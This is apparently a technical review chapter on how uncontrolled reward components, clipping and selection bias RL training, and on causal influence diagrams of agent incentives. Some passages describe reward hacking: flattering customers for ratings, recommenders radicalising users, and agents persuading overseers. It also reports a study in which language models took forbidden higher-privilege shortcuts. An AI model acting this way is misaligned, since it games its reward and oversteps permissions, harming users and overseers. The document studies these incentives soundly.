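In the support example, cheerful customers rate useful replies 8 and useless replies 7, while other customers rate them 4 and 3. When all four combinations of mood and reply are equally common, the top half contains the 8s and the 7s. Half of these ratings followed useless replies, so imitating the top half doesn't teach the assistant to prefer useful ones. If the company instead selects the top half within each mood, it keeps the 8s and the 4s, which all followed useful replies.

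More data doesn't help the first method. Whatever the probability of a useful reply, the top half of all episodes are those with cheerful customers, and useful replies are exactly as common among them as among all episodes. The zero-mean proof doesn't apply because it relies on splitting the return into a controlled and an uncontrolled term. Selection replaces the return with a 1 if it passes the cutoff and a 0 if it doesn't, which can't be split this way. The policy therefore learns to pass the cutoff as often as possible, but with moods 4 points apart, a useful reply never changes whether an episode passes. If moods instead followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 2, 60% of the selected replies would be useful, so the assistant would learn, though less efficiently than with selection within each mood.

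Selection can also make a policy worse if some actions are riskier than others. Suppose the assistant can answer plainly, which always earns a 5, or tell a joke, which earns a 10 from one customer in five and a 0 from the rest, for an average of 2. If the assistant uses both equally often, the best tenth of its episodes is all jokes.

#### Policies that aim for a chosen return

A return-conditioned policy is a network trained on all the recorded episodes to predict the action from the state and the return that followed. The trainer then gives it a high return as input to get actions. The Decision Transformer (2021) made this approach popular. With enough data, the network learns how likely each action was in the records, given the state and the return that followed. Hindsight credit assignment uses the same kind of probability, but not as the policy.

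A network trained on the plain answers and jokes will always tell a joke when asked for a reward of 10, because every 10 in its records followed a joke. It will earn 2 on average. In the original support example, a network that can't see the customer's mood always sends the useless reply when asked for a 7 and the useful reply when asked for a 4. If it can see the mood and the company asks for an 8 from a gloomy customer, it has no matching example to copy.

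Two papers from 2022 addressed this problem. *You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, showed that return-conditioned policies fail in environments with chance events. Their method groups episodes so that the grouping carries no information about luck, then replaces each return with its group's average. In the joke example, the two groups would have averages of 5 and 2, so a request for a 5 would produce plain answers. *Dichotomy of Control*, by Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future and constrains the summary to contain no information about chance in the rewards or next states. The method of Mesnard and colleagues does the reverse, keeping luck in its summary and removing the action.

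The Advantage-Conditioned Transformer (2023) uses an estimated advantage instead of the return as the target. This works only if the estimate averages over random outcomes. In the joke example, the average rating is 3.5, so the true advantages are +1.5 for the plain answer and −1.5 for the joke. If the trainer instead subtracted 3.5 from each individual rating, a joke would again have the highest value, +6.5.

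### Clipping and other asymmetries in the update

PPO and GRPO often use one batch of responses for several updates. To keep the policy from moving too far, they compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, the training objective for that token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip limits ρ to the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. If A is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. If A is negative, it stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

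These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. The table shows the range in which each token still contributes and the corresponding change in its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit | Rise in log-odds | Lower limit | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | unlimited | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

A token with a probability of 0.90 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never stops an upward push but can stop a downward one. The unlikely token reaches its upward limit slightly sooner than its downward one. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but clipping can keep these pushes from cancelling, and the result can favour whatever the model already tends to write. This happens only if the ratio leaves the permitted range. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1,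 so clipping has no effect.

Trainers also often limit the length of the whole gradient, which can bias an update even when it is the only one for that batch. Suppose the support assistant sends the useful reply 10% of the time and is trained without a baseline. A useful reply then gives a gradient of 3.6 or 7.2, depending on the customer's mood, and a useless one gives −0.3 or −0.7. The average is +0.09, which is correct. If the trainer limits the length to 1, every useful reply contributes +1, the useless ones still contribute −0.3 or −0.7, and the average becomes −0.35. Training then makes the useful reply rarer. Smaller steps would not correct the direction, but averaging the gradient over many customers before applying the limit would.

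The Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, can create a similar bias. Mao, Yu and colleagues point out that Adam's average step can be nonzero even when the average gradient is zero.

### Language models trained on random rewards

A policy cannot control a reward set by a coin toss, and the plain policy gradient update from such a reward is zero in expectation. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 chosen at random for each response. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. When every response received 0, the model didn't change, because all the advantages were zero. Random rewards often failed to help models from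 the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthened a useful behavior the model already had, writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although the model could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%.

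This habit explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 90% would have increased overall accuracy by 8 points, and writing code in every answer would have increased it by only 11.5. The rest of the gain must have come from higher accuracy in answers with code, answers without code, or both.

#### Evidence on the clipping explanation

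In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with and without clipping. Runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Another model, a version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients became extremely large.

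Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiments, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero. Its accumulated effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, whereas that of a steady bias grows in proportion to the number. A bias one seventeenth as large as the noise would therefore have an equal accumulated effect after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps.

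In the Qwen experiments, the model's responses consistently became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Chen and colleagues prove that for a policy with two actions, one unclipped update on random rewards is expected to reduce variety if the more likely action has a probability below about 82%, and to increase it otherwise. The expected change is proportional to the square of the step size.

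Their own explanation is that accurate models lose less from random rewards. If n of G responses are correct, ordinary rewards would give the correct ones a total credit, before normalisation, of

n(G − n)/G

With random rewards, that credit averages zero, and its variance is a quarter of this expression. For 16 responses, the variance is 1 when 8 are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. This may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but the variance is also 0.44 when only 2 are correct. An average credit of zero also gives no reason to expect accuracy to rise.

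#### Memorised test answers

A rival explanation is that Qwen models had seen the test problems before, and that training made them better at recalling the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found evidence of such contamination and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the models that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall.

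The results of Shao and colleagues partly support this explanation. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the changes from all rewards except the one for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points.

But contamination is unlikely to explain every case. Mao, Yu and colleagues generated new arithmetic word problems from templates, kept 200 for testing, and still found large gains from random rewards in some runs. The model is less likely to have memorised answers to new problems, but its training data included many similar ones, and some of the generated problems could have appeared there too.

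#### Random rewards at many stages of training

Mao, Yu and colleagues trained 37 versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its development. Each version had eight runs with random rewards and four with correct ones. Every run lasted 500 steps and used groups of four responses.

None of the 200 random-reward runs from the first stage of the model's training, on general web text, ended with an accuracy of 50% or more. In the second stage, which added more specialised data including school-level mathematics, 15 of 96 did. Another 20 reached 50% but ended below it. Across all 96 runs, accuracy rose by an average of only 3.7 points. It ended more than 10 points above where it started in 22 runs and more than 10 points below in 33.

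The most favourable version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 78%. A run that starts this low can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5, so even undirected changes can raise the average. The researchers increased the number of runs to 32 for the final version of the second stage. Three of these runs gained more than 10 points and 15 fell to 5% or less. The average fell from about 20.5% to 14%.

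These experiments also suggest that random reward can produce gains without clipping. In an earlier set of 30 random-reward runs, no token's ratio left the permitted range, yet five runs gained more than 10 points. All five used groups of four, and none of the 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much. However, a larger preliminary search of 1,224 runs found almost no difference between the group sizes, with gains in 11.4% of runs with groups of four and 10.9% of runs with groups of eight.

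In another test, a version of the model from the end of the first stage and one from early in the second learned from the same responses and random rewards, without clipping. There were 16 pairs of runs for each set of responses. On responses written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version gained 0.6. On responses written by the later version, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. This suggests that the effect depends on what the model is ready to learn as well as on the responses. The evidence is limited, because only one of six planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and it showed that the later version changed more, not that it improved more.

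Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers scored the answers. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or more fell below 50% when answers had to be in the requested format to count, and 11 scored zero. The models produced more correct numbers but did not reliably follow the instructions.

### Noise added for exploration

Noise can also help a policy that has stopped trying new actions. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a random number to every reward, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero. The noise starts large and shrinks steadily during training. They tested this with PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, a method that learns from stored experience, in simulations of walking robots, robot arms and robotic hands. The versions with noise consistently outperformed those without it and escaped some poor solutions.

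The method is most useful when real rewards are rare. If an agent in a maze gets a reward only at the exit, nearly every early episode ends with zero reward, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Random rewards make the agent favour different actions at different times, which may lead it to the exit by chance. Ma and colleagues prove that after one gradient step on noisy targets, a network's average output is the same in expectation but its outputs vary more between inputs. They argue that this extra variation makes the agent visit a wider range of states.

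That last step doesn't always hold. In the support example, a single lucky rating made the assistant send one reply much more often, which reduced the variety of its actions. Chen and colleagues' result for two actions also shows that random rewards can reduce variety within a policy even when they increase differences between training runs.

The schedule for shrinking the noise can also fail. If every real reward is zero and the trainer divides advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, the division scales the noise back to full size, however small it has become. The noise fades as intended only once the agent starts to find real rewards or the trainer turns the noise off completely.

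### What smaller steps and more samples can fix

A trainer who suspects that uncontrolled reward is shifting a policy can reduce the step size or average each update over more episodes. The table shows which effects these changes reduce.

| Effect | Smaller steps | More samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Weaker | Weaker |
| Shift in the average result from noise | Weaker | Weaker |
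| Clipping of probability ratios | Weaker | Weaker |
| Limit on the gradient's length | Same bias in direction | Weaker |
| Selection by raw return | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Conditioning on raw return | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Smaller steps help only if the real reward moves the policy in a consistent direction. With purely random rewards, the spread between runs grows with the step size times the square root of the number of updates. Halving the step size but running four times as many updates therefore leaves both the spread and the average shift from noise about the same.

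Selection and return-conditioning are different because they change the policy's objective, as does dividing by the group's standard deviation. More data only makes the policy better at the wrong objective. To correct this, the trainer has to compare episodes with similar luck, or average over the luck, before choosing what to imitate.

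## Which variables an agent has an incentive to control

The distortions in the previous section come from how a policy learns, but even a perfectly trained policy may gain by influencing the inputs its reward depends on. To find out when, researchers ask what a policy with the highest possible expected reward would do. The answer depends on which variables affect which others, so they start by drawing the decision problem as a causal graph.

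### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram has decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and chance nodes for all other variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, and the agent's total utility is their sum.

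Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a system will behave if it optimises a given objective. The analysis covers one decision at a time, which may be a single reply, a prediction or the choice of a whole policy for a longer task.

The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not by how much. A full model adds the probabilities and the utility values. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues define four incentive concepts and give a test for whether a graph admits each one. The tests use only the graph. If a graph fails a test, no model with that graph has the incentive.

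### Value of information and response incentives

A variable has value of information if the agent can achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before the decision:

max E[U] with X observed > max E[U] with X unobserved

Each maximum is over the policies available to the agent. The variable can't be an effect of the decision, because the information link would then create a loop.

The graphical test covers only utilities that the decision can affect, since information about any other utility gives the agent no reason to choose differently. The test is whether X could still provide information about one of these utilities once the agent knows its decision and its other observations. A rule called d-separation determines this from the arrows. Information can pass along a chain, A → B → C, or between two effects of a common cause, A ← B → C, unless B is already known. If B is a common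 effect, A → B ← C, information passes only if B or something it affects is known.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to stay fit. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't measure, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The step count has value of information because activity affects both steps and fitness. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count has none, because it adds no information beyond the step count itself. Physical activity has value of information even though the system can't observe it.

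A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would sometimes change its decision when someone changes that variable. The test is to remove every information link that fails the value-of-information test, then look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. This works because a change in the variable can affect the decision only through something the agent observes, and an optimal policy can ignore useless observations.

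A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical group, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender has no effect on grades. Race has no value of information, because the school already provides everything race could reveal about the grade. But it has a response incentive, because every optimal predictor uses the school and therefore responds to race. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information because the predictor would use it if it were available.

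### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could increase its expected utility by also choosing how that variable is set. The useless information links are again removed first, but the test is then whether a chain of arrows leads from the variable to a utility. The chain may pass through the decision. For example, a more accurate step count would improve fitness by improving the recommendation.

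Value of control does not depend on what the agent is able to do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it. The paper therefore defines a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive.

The definition separates the decision's effect through X from its other effects. Suppose the agent makes its usual optimal decision, but X takes the value it would have had under another decision, d. Write the resulting utility as U(X_d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

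E[ U(X_d) | observations ] ≠ E[ U | observations ]

for some alternative d. In the example from earlier in which Monday's reply affects Thursday's mood, the best reply on Monday is patient and earns 0 that day and 7 on Thursday. If the assistant sent the patient reply but the customer's mood on Thursday were the one a curt reply would have caused, the total would be 3. Since 3 differs from 7, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on Thursday's mood.

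The graphical test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and then from X to a utility. If no chain links the decision to X, X has the same value under every decision, so replacing its value with the one it would have under another decision changes nothing. If the chain reaches X but doesn't continue to a utility, the decision can change X, but that change doesn't affect the utility.

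An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable if it gains nothing through that variable, even if its actions change the variable as a side effect. If the company subtracts the effect of Thursday's mood from the reward, the agent no longer has an incentive to control that mood, but the curt reply becomes optimal and still spoils it.

### The customer's mood in three diagrams

The table applies the four tests to three versions of the support example. In the first, mood and reply have separate utility nodes. In the second, angry customers value a refund and curious ones value instructions, so mood and reply share a utility node. In the third, Monday's reply affects Thursday's mood.

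| Role of the mood | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a separate amount to the rating | No | No | Yes | No |
| Determines which reply is better | Possible | Possible if the assistant observes the mood or a sign of it | Possible | No |
| Depends on an earlier reply | Not defined for that reply | No | Possible | Possible |

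The first row describes a purely additive uncontrolled component. If the assistant could make every customer cheerful, the average rating for useful replies would rise from 6 to 8, so the mood has value of control. But no arrow runs from the reply to the mood, and knowing the mood wouldn't help the assistant choose a reply, so an optimal assistant ignores it. Mood does add noise to training, which is a problem for the learning method but gives the finished policy no reason to act differently.

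In the second row, observing the mood raises the best average reward from 1/2 to 1. Controlling the mood helps only if the assistant can't see it. The assistant could then make every customer angry and always offer a refund, which would also raise the average to 1. An assistant that can see the mood already earns 1 without controlling it. The graph passes the value-of-control test in both cases, so the entry is "possible".

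In the third row, the mood comes after the decision, so the assistant can't take it into account in Monday's reply. Here the instrumental control incentive leads to patience, which is what the company wants. The same graph would also describe an assistant that improves Thursday's ratings by giving refunds the company can't afford.

### Content recommendation

In Everitt and colleagues' main safety example, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The designers want posts that match the user's interests, but they don't want the system to get clicks more easily by making the user's opinions more extreme.

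The user's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, which the system observes when it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and these later opinions.

Every variable in this graph other than the decision can have value of control, including the original opinions, which the system can't change. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a chain from the posts to the utility, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive. The designers want the system to have an incentive to control the clicks but not the later opinions.

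Designers can remove a recommender system's incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, using predictions from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to show content the user likes, because those posts get more predicted clicks.

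This works only if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Suppose the system can show a user either two gardening posts or two angry political ones. The user clicks each gardening post with probability 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). They click the first political post with probability 0.3, but it makes them angry, and they click the second with probability 0.9.

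| | Two gardening posts | Two political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Predicted clicks, from posts shown individually | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Predicted clicks, from records of posts shown in pairs | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A system rewarded for real clicks prefers the political posts, but one rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model trained on posts shown individually does not. If the company instead trains the model on records of pairs of posts, the average click rate for political posts is 0.6, because it includes clicks from users who are already angry. The system then prefers the political posts again, although its reward no longer depends directly on the user's opinions. Regular retraining can cause the same problem if each new model learns from users whose opinions the system has already changed.

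### Limits of the diagrams

#### Additive rewards within one node

Most reward functions produce a single number, so the natural diagram for the support example has one rating node with arrows from both mood and reply. Mood passes the test for value of information because knowing it would be useful under some reward functions with these two inputs. The actual reward just adds the inputs, so the value of information is zero, but the arrows don't show this. Someone has to know that the reward is additive and draw two utility nodes to get the answers in the first row of the mood table.

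*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for this step, starting from a causal graph and a value function broken into local terms. Each variable with a nonzero term gets its own value node, with arrows from that variable and from the variables it directly causes. If the assistant can't observe the mood, there is no arrow between mood and reply, and the procedure produces a separate node for each. Using the procedure requires knowing the value function, which the graph alone doesn't provide.

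#### Strength

The tests identify which incentives are possible but don't measure how strong they are. Suppose Monday's reply changes Thursday's mood by only 0.01 points instead of 4, so that the mood adds 7 after a patient reply and 6.99 after a curt one. The curt reply now earns 7.99 in total and the patient one earns 7. The diagram is the same, and there is still an instrumental control incentive on the mood, but it is far too weak to affect the choice. To find out whether the incentive matters, a company has to estimate the size of each effect.

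#### Missing arrows

The tests are only as reliable as the graph. If the company leaves out the arrow from Monday's reply to Thursday's mood, the tests will wrongly rule out an incentive. The methods for discovering exogenous variables can miss such an arrow when an action's effect is small, nonlinear or rare. More data from ordinary operation may not help, because some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, as *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains.

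Designers know part of the causal graph because they choose what the agent observes and what its reward depends on, but they usually know much less about how users or markets respond. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

#### Policies that are not optimal

The analysis describes optimal policies, or agents that Carey and colleagues call "smart enough" to do what helps them reach their goals. A partly trained policy may respond to variables that an optimal one would ignore. If the support assistant sees each customer's mood and trains with a constant baseline, it may settle early on one reply for cheerful customers, because their ratings are all above the baseline, while still trying different replies with gloomy ones. It would treat the two groups differently even though there is no response incentive on mood.

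A policy can also fail to respond to an incentive. If the assistant has never sent a patient reply on a Monday, it has had no chance to learn that patience improves Thursday's ratings. Levine (2026) also notes in *Math for AI Safety* that agents often don't adopt the reward they were trained on as their goal, especially in situations unlike those in training.

### Several decisions

Most reinforcement learning tasks involve many decisions. One way to analyse them is to treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision. Another is to fix the policy for later steps and analyse only the current decision. Neither approach shows which observations matter at each step when none of the decisions has been fixed.

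van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first exact test of this kind. It removes useless information links one at a time, because removing one link can make another useless. Suppose one program reads a customer's mood and writes a note for a second program, which sends the reply. If the second program can also read the mood itself, it doesn't need the note. Once that link is gone, the first program has no use for the mood either. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph, and observing a chance variable can have positive value exactly when its link remains.

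The proof requires that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed for earlier ones. This is true of every agent that remembers everything it has observed and done, and of some that forget. For other forgetful agents, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some conditions of a proposed test are necessary. Whether the rest are necessary is an open question.

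Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the instrumental control test to each action in a multi-step task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can have an incentive to use an action to control any state or reward from the current step to the end of the episode. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on the current reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. They prove that, with this method, the agent can have an incentive to control only the current step's state, reward and approval.

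In the Monday and Thursday example, training on Monday's reward alone would favour the curt reply, which earns 1 instead of 0. If an overseer predicts that patience is worth 4 points on Thursday and adds them to Monday's reward, the patient reply earns 4 and the curt reply still earns 1. The overseer must not use Thursday's actual rating to make this prediction, because Monday's reply would once again affect the reward through Thursday's mood.

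Under MONA, an agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad reply will work well. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model won't show it, since the model may have learned it elsewhere.

### Inferring incentives from trained systems

The diagrams predict behaviour from a known objective. Researchers have also recently tried to infer an agent's beliefs or goals from its choices.

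Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt for agents whose utility is known. An observer changes the environment, tells the agent about the change and notes when the agent's choice switches. Suppose the company tells the support assistant what share of customers is angry, but not which ones. If refunds satisfy every angry customer and instructions satisfy every curious one, the assistant should switch to refunds when the share passes 1/2. If it switches at 1/3 instead, and the company knows that the assistant expects refunds to satisfy every angry customer, the company can infer that the assistant is acting as though instructions satisfy only half of the curious ones.

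Enough such tests of a perfectly adaptable agent reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent makes small mistakes, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to them. But the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its utility depends on. It therefore covers an assistant choosing between refunds and instructions, but not one that can change a customer's later mood.

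A second theorem, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, covers tasks with several steps. If an agent can achieve a large enough variety of goals, its policy alone is enough to recover the probabilities with which its actions change the state of the environment. For goals that chain n smaller goals together, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

An observer who knows neither an agent's goal nor its model of the world can't infer both from behaviour alone. If the assistant replies patiently on Monday, it may value Thursday's rating, or it may wrongly expect patience to earn a higher rating on Monday. It has an incentive to control the user's mood on Thursday only in the first case.

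#### Predictions for new situations

Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour in one environment may not determine its behaviour in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical system that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two models of the world that fit all the existing records. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these people and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

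Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the records limit the system's possible choices. Observing the system in more environments or knowing the causal structure narrows the range of possible choices. The range widens if the system has learned a different goal that is closely related to the measured one. If the system learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, the records can't rule out any choice.

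#### Experiments with language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 20 billion parameters moved through a grid towards a goal. In one version, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. A causal diagram of this version has a path from the model's moves through the key to the goal, so an instrumental control incentive on the key is possible. The model picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another version there was no door, so the key had no effect on success, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

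In the version without a door, 97% of the model's moves were optimal on average, but 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a useless object can still distract the model if it resembles a goal, which an incentive analysis would not predict.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models break instructions more often when doing so is useful. Ten models were given seven office and computing tasks, such as submitting a job before a deadline. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, such as using an account with higher privileges than the assigned one. The study changed one condition at a time, and the models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 trials.

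The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline when the approved method was blocked and only a forbidden shortcut could complete the task. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The shortcut could lead to success in both the baseline and the blocked condition, so the graphical test gives the same answer for both. The conditions differ in the strength of the incentive, which the graph doesn't show.

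Two of the ten models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, although all ten faced the same tasks. Differences in ability may explain part of this, because a model can act on an incentive only if it can find and use the shortcut. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of goal-directedness that accounts for ability by scoring performance from 0, for random choices, to 1, for full use of the model's abilities. For example, if a model would earn 20 points by choosing randomly and 80 by fully using its abilities, earning 50 gives it a score of 0.5. The task must have a known goal, and the model's abilities must be estimated well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, whether it relies on a model's behaviour or on its internal states.

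## When the policy can change its own inputs

A customer's mood is no longer an uncontrolled component of the rating if the conversation has several turns, if the same customers return, or if the company retrains the assistant on its own past conversations. The mood is still fixed before each reply, but it now depends partly on earlier ones.

### A conversation of two turns

Suppose each conversation has two turns, and the final rating depends on the customer's mood at the end. As before, a solved problem adds 1, a gloomy mood adds 3 and a cheerful mood adds 7. If the assistant spends both turns on the problem, it solves 90% of problems and leaves the two moods equally likely. If it spends the first turn on flattery, the chance of a cheerful mood rises to 70%, but it solves only 40% of problems.

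| | Problems solved | Average mood | Average rating | Rating minus mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve directly | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Flatter first | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 |

The rating favours flattery by 0.3 points. Subtracting the final mood reverses this and favours solving the problem by 0.5.

The methods that remove the effect of a fixed mood don't help here. A baseline that depends on the mood on arrival subtracts the same amount from both strategies, and so does a group mean. If half of a large group of conversations begin with flattery, the mean rating is 6.05, so flattery gets an average advantage of +0.15 and solving directly gets −0.15.

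The zero-mean proof no longer applies because the average mood depends on the policy. If C is the part of the reward that comes from mood, its average contribution to the policy gradient is

E[ C ∇log π ] = ∇E[ C ]

C contributes nothing to the expected gradient when the policy can't affect C's average. Here, if the assistant flatters with probability p, the average mood is 5 + 0.8p. With a single parameter, as in the earlier examples, mood contributes 0.8p(1 − p) to the expected gradient and solved problems contribute −0.5p(1 − p), so training increases flattery.

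Subtracting the final mood removes the first term. The company wants solved problems, so this change in the gradient is the intended correction. If the company wanted the highest possible ratings, the change would be an error, the same kind of bias caused by using the thank-you notes as a baseline.

A partial correction can be enough. If the company subtracts a share c of the mood's effect, flattery gains 0.8(1 − c) from mood and loses 0.5 from unsolved problems. Solving problems directly becomes the better strategy once c exceeds 0.375. If the company's mood classifier captures only a third of the effect, the company will still train its assistant to flatter.

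### Control over when the episode ends

A policy can control a component of the reward even if that component is the same at every step. Suppose the company adds a constant reward c for each turn. If every conversation lasts ten turns, the constant adds 10c and has no effect on the best policy. But if the assistant decides when to close the conversation, it can collect more of this reward by continuing.

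For example, the assistant may be able to solve the problem now, earning 1 and ending the conversation, or wait for one more turn. Solving it now earns c + 1, and waiting earns c + γ(c + 1), so waiting is better if

c > (1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99, a constant of just over 0.01 is enough. The same comparison applies at every later turn, so the best policy never solves the problem.

A negative constant can make the assistant give up. If each turn adds −0.1 to the return and a solution takes 12 turns, solving the problem gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while closing the conversation after one turn gives −0.1. A trainer can accidentally cause either problem by subtracting the average reward from every step, which changes the return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. Subtracting one fixed number from the whole return is harmless.

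### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. Some of these changes are useful, such as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender that is supposed to predict clicks can also improve its accuracy by making users more predictable.

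Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. They are mainly concerned that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even though the reward stays the same. They test for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
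|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Within one step, the previous action is like the customer's mood on arrival, because the agent can't change it. Having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward whatever the agent does now, and cooperating now always lowers the reward by 0.5. But over many steps, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The test uses a discount factor of zero, so the agent should defect, since only its current reward counts. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its future inputs.

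Plain REINFORCE passed the test. Agents often failed with the addition of population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happen to cooperate give themselves better inputs, so they score higher and the method copies them. Failures were more common in larger populations and with more frequent replacement. The same failure occurred in a prediction task where an inaccurate prediction made a later target easier to predict.

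Further experiments separated two causes of cooperation. The first is that the outer layer of training can optimise over a longer period than the inner one. When the researchers used REINFORCE as the outer layer instead of population-based training, agents cooperated only if REINFORCE added up rewards over more than one step. The second is correlation between an agent's successive actions. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer layer kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Such an agent usually repeats its preferred action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while much of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although it is worse in either state.

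A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

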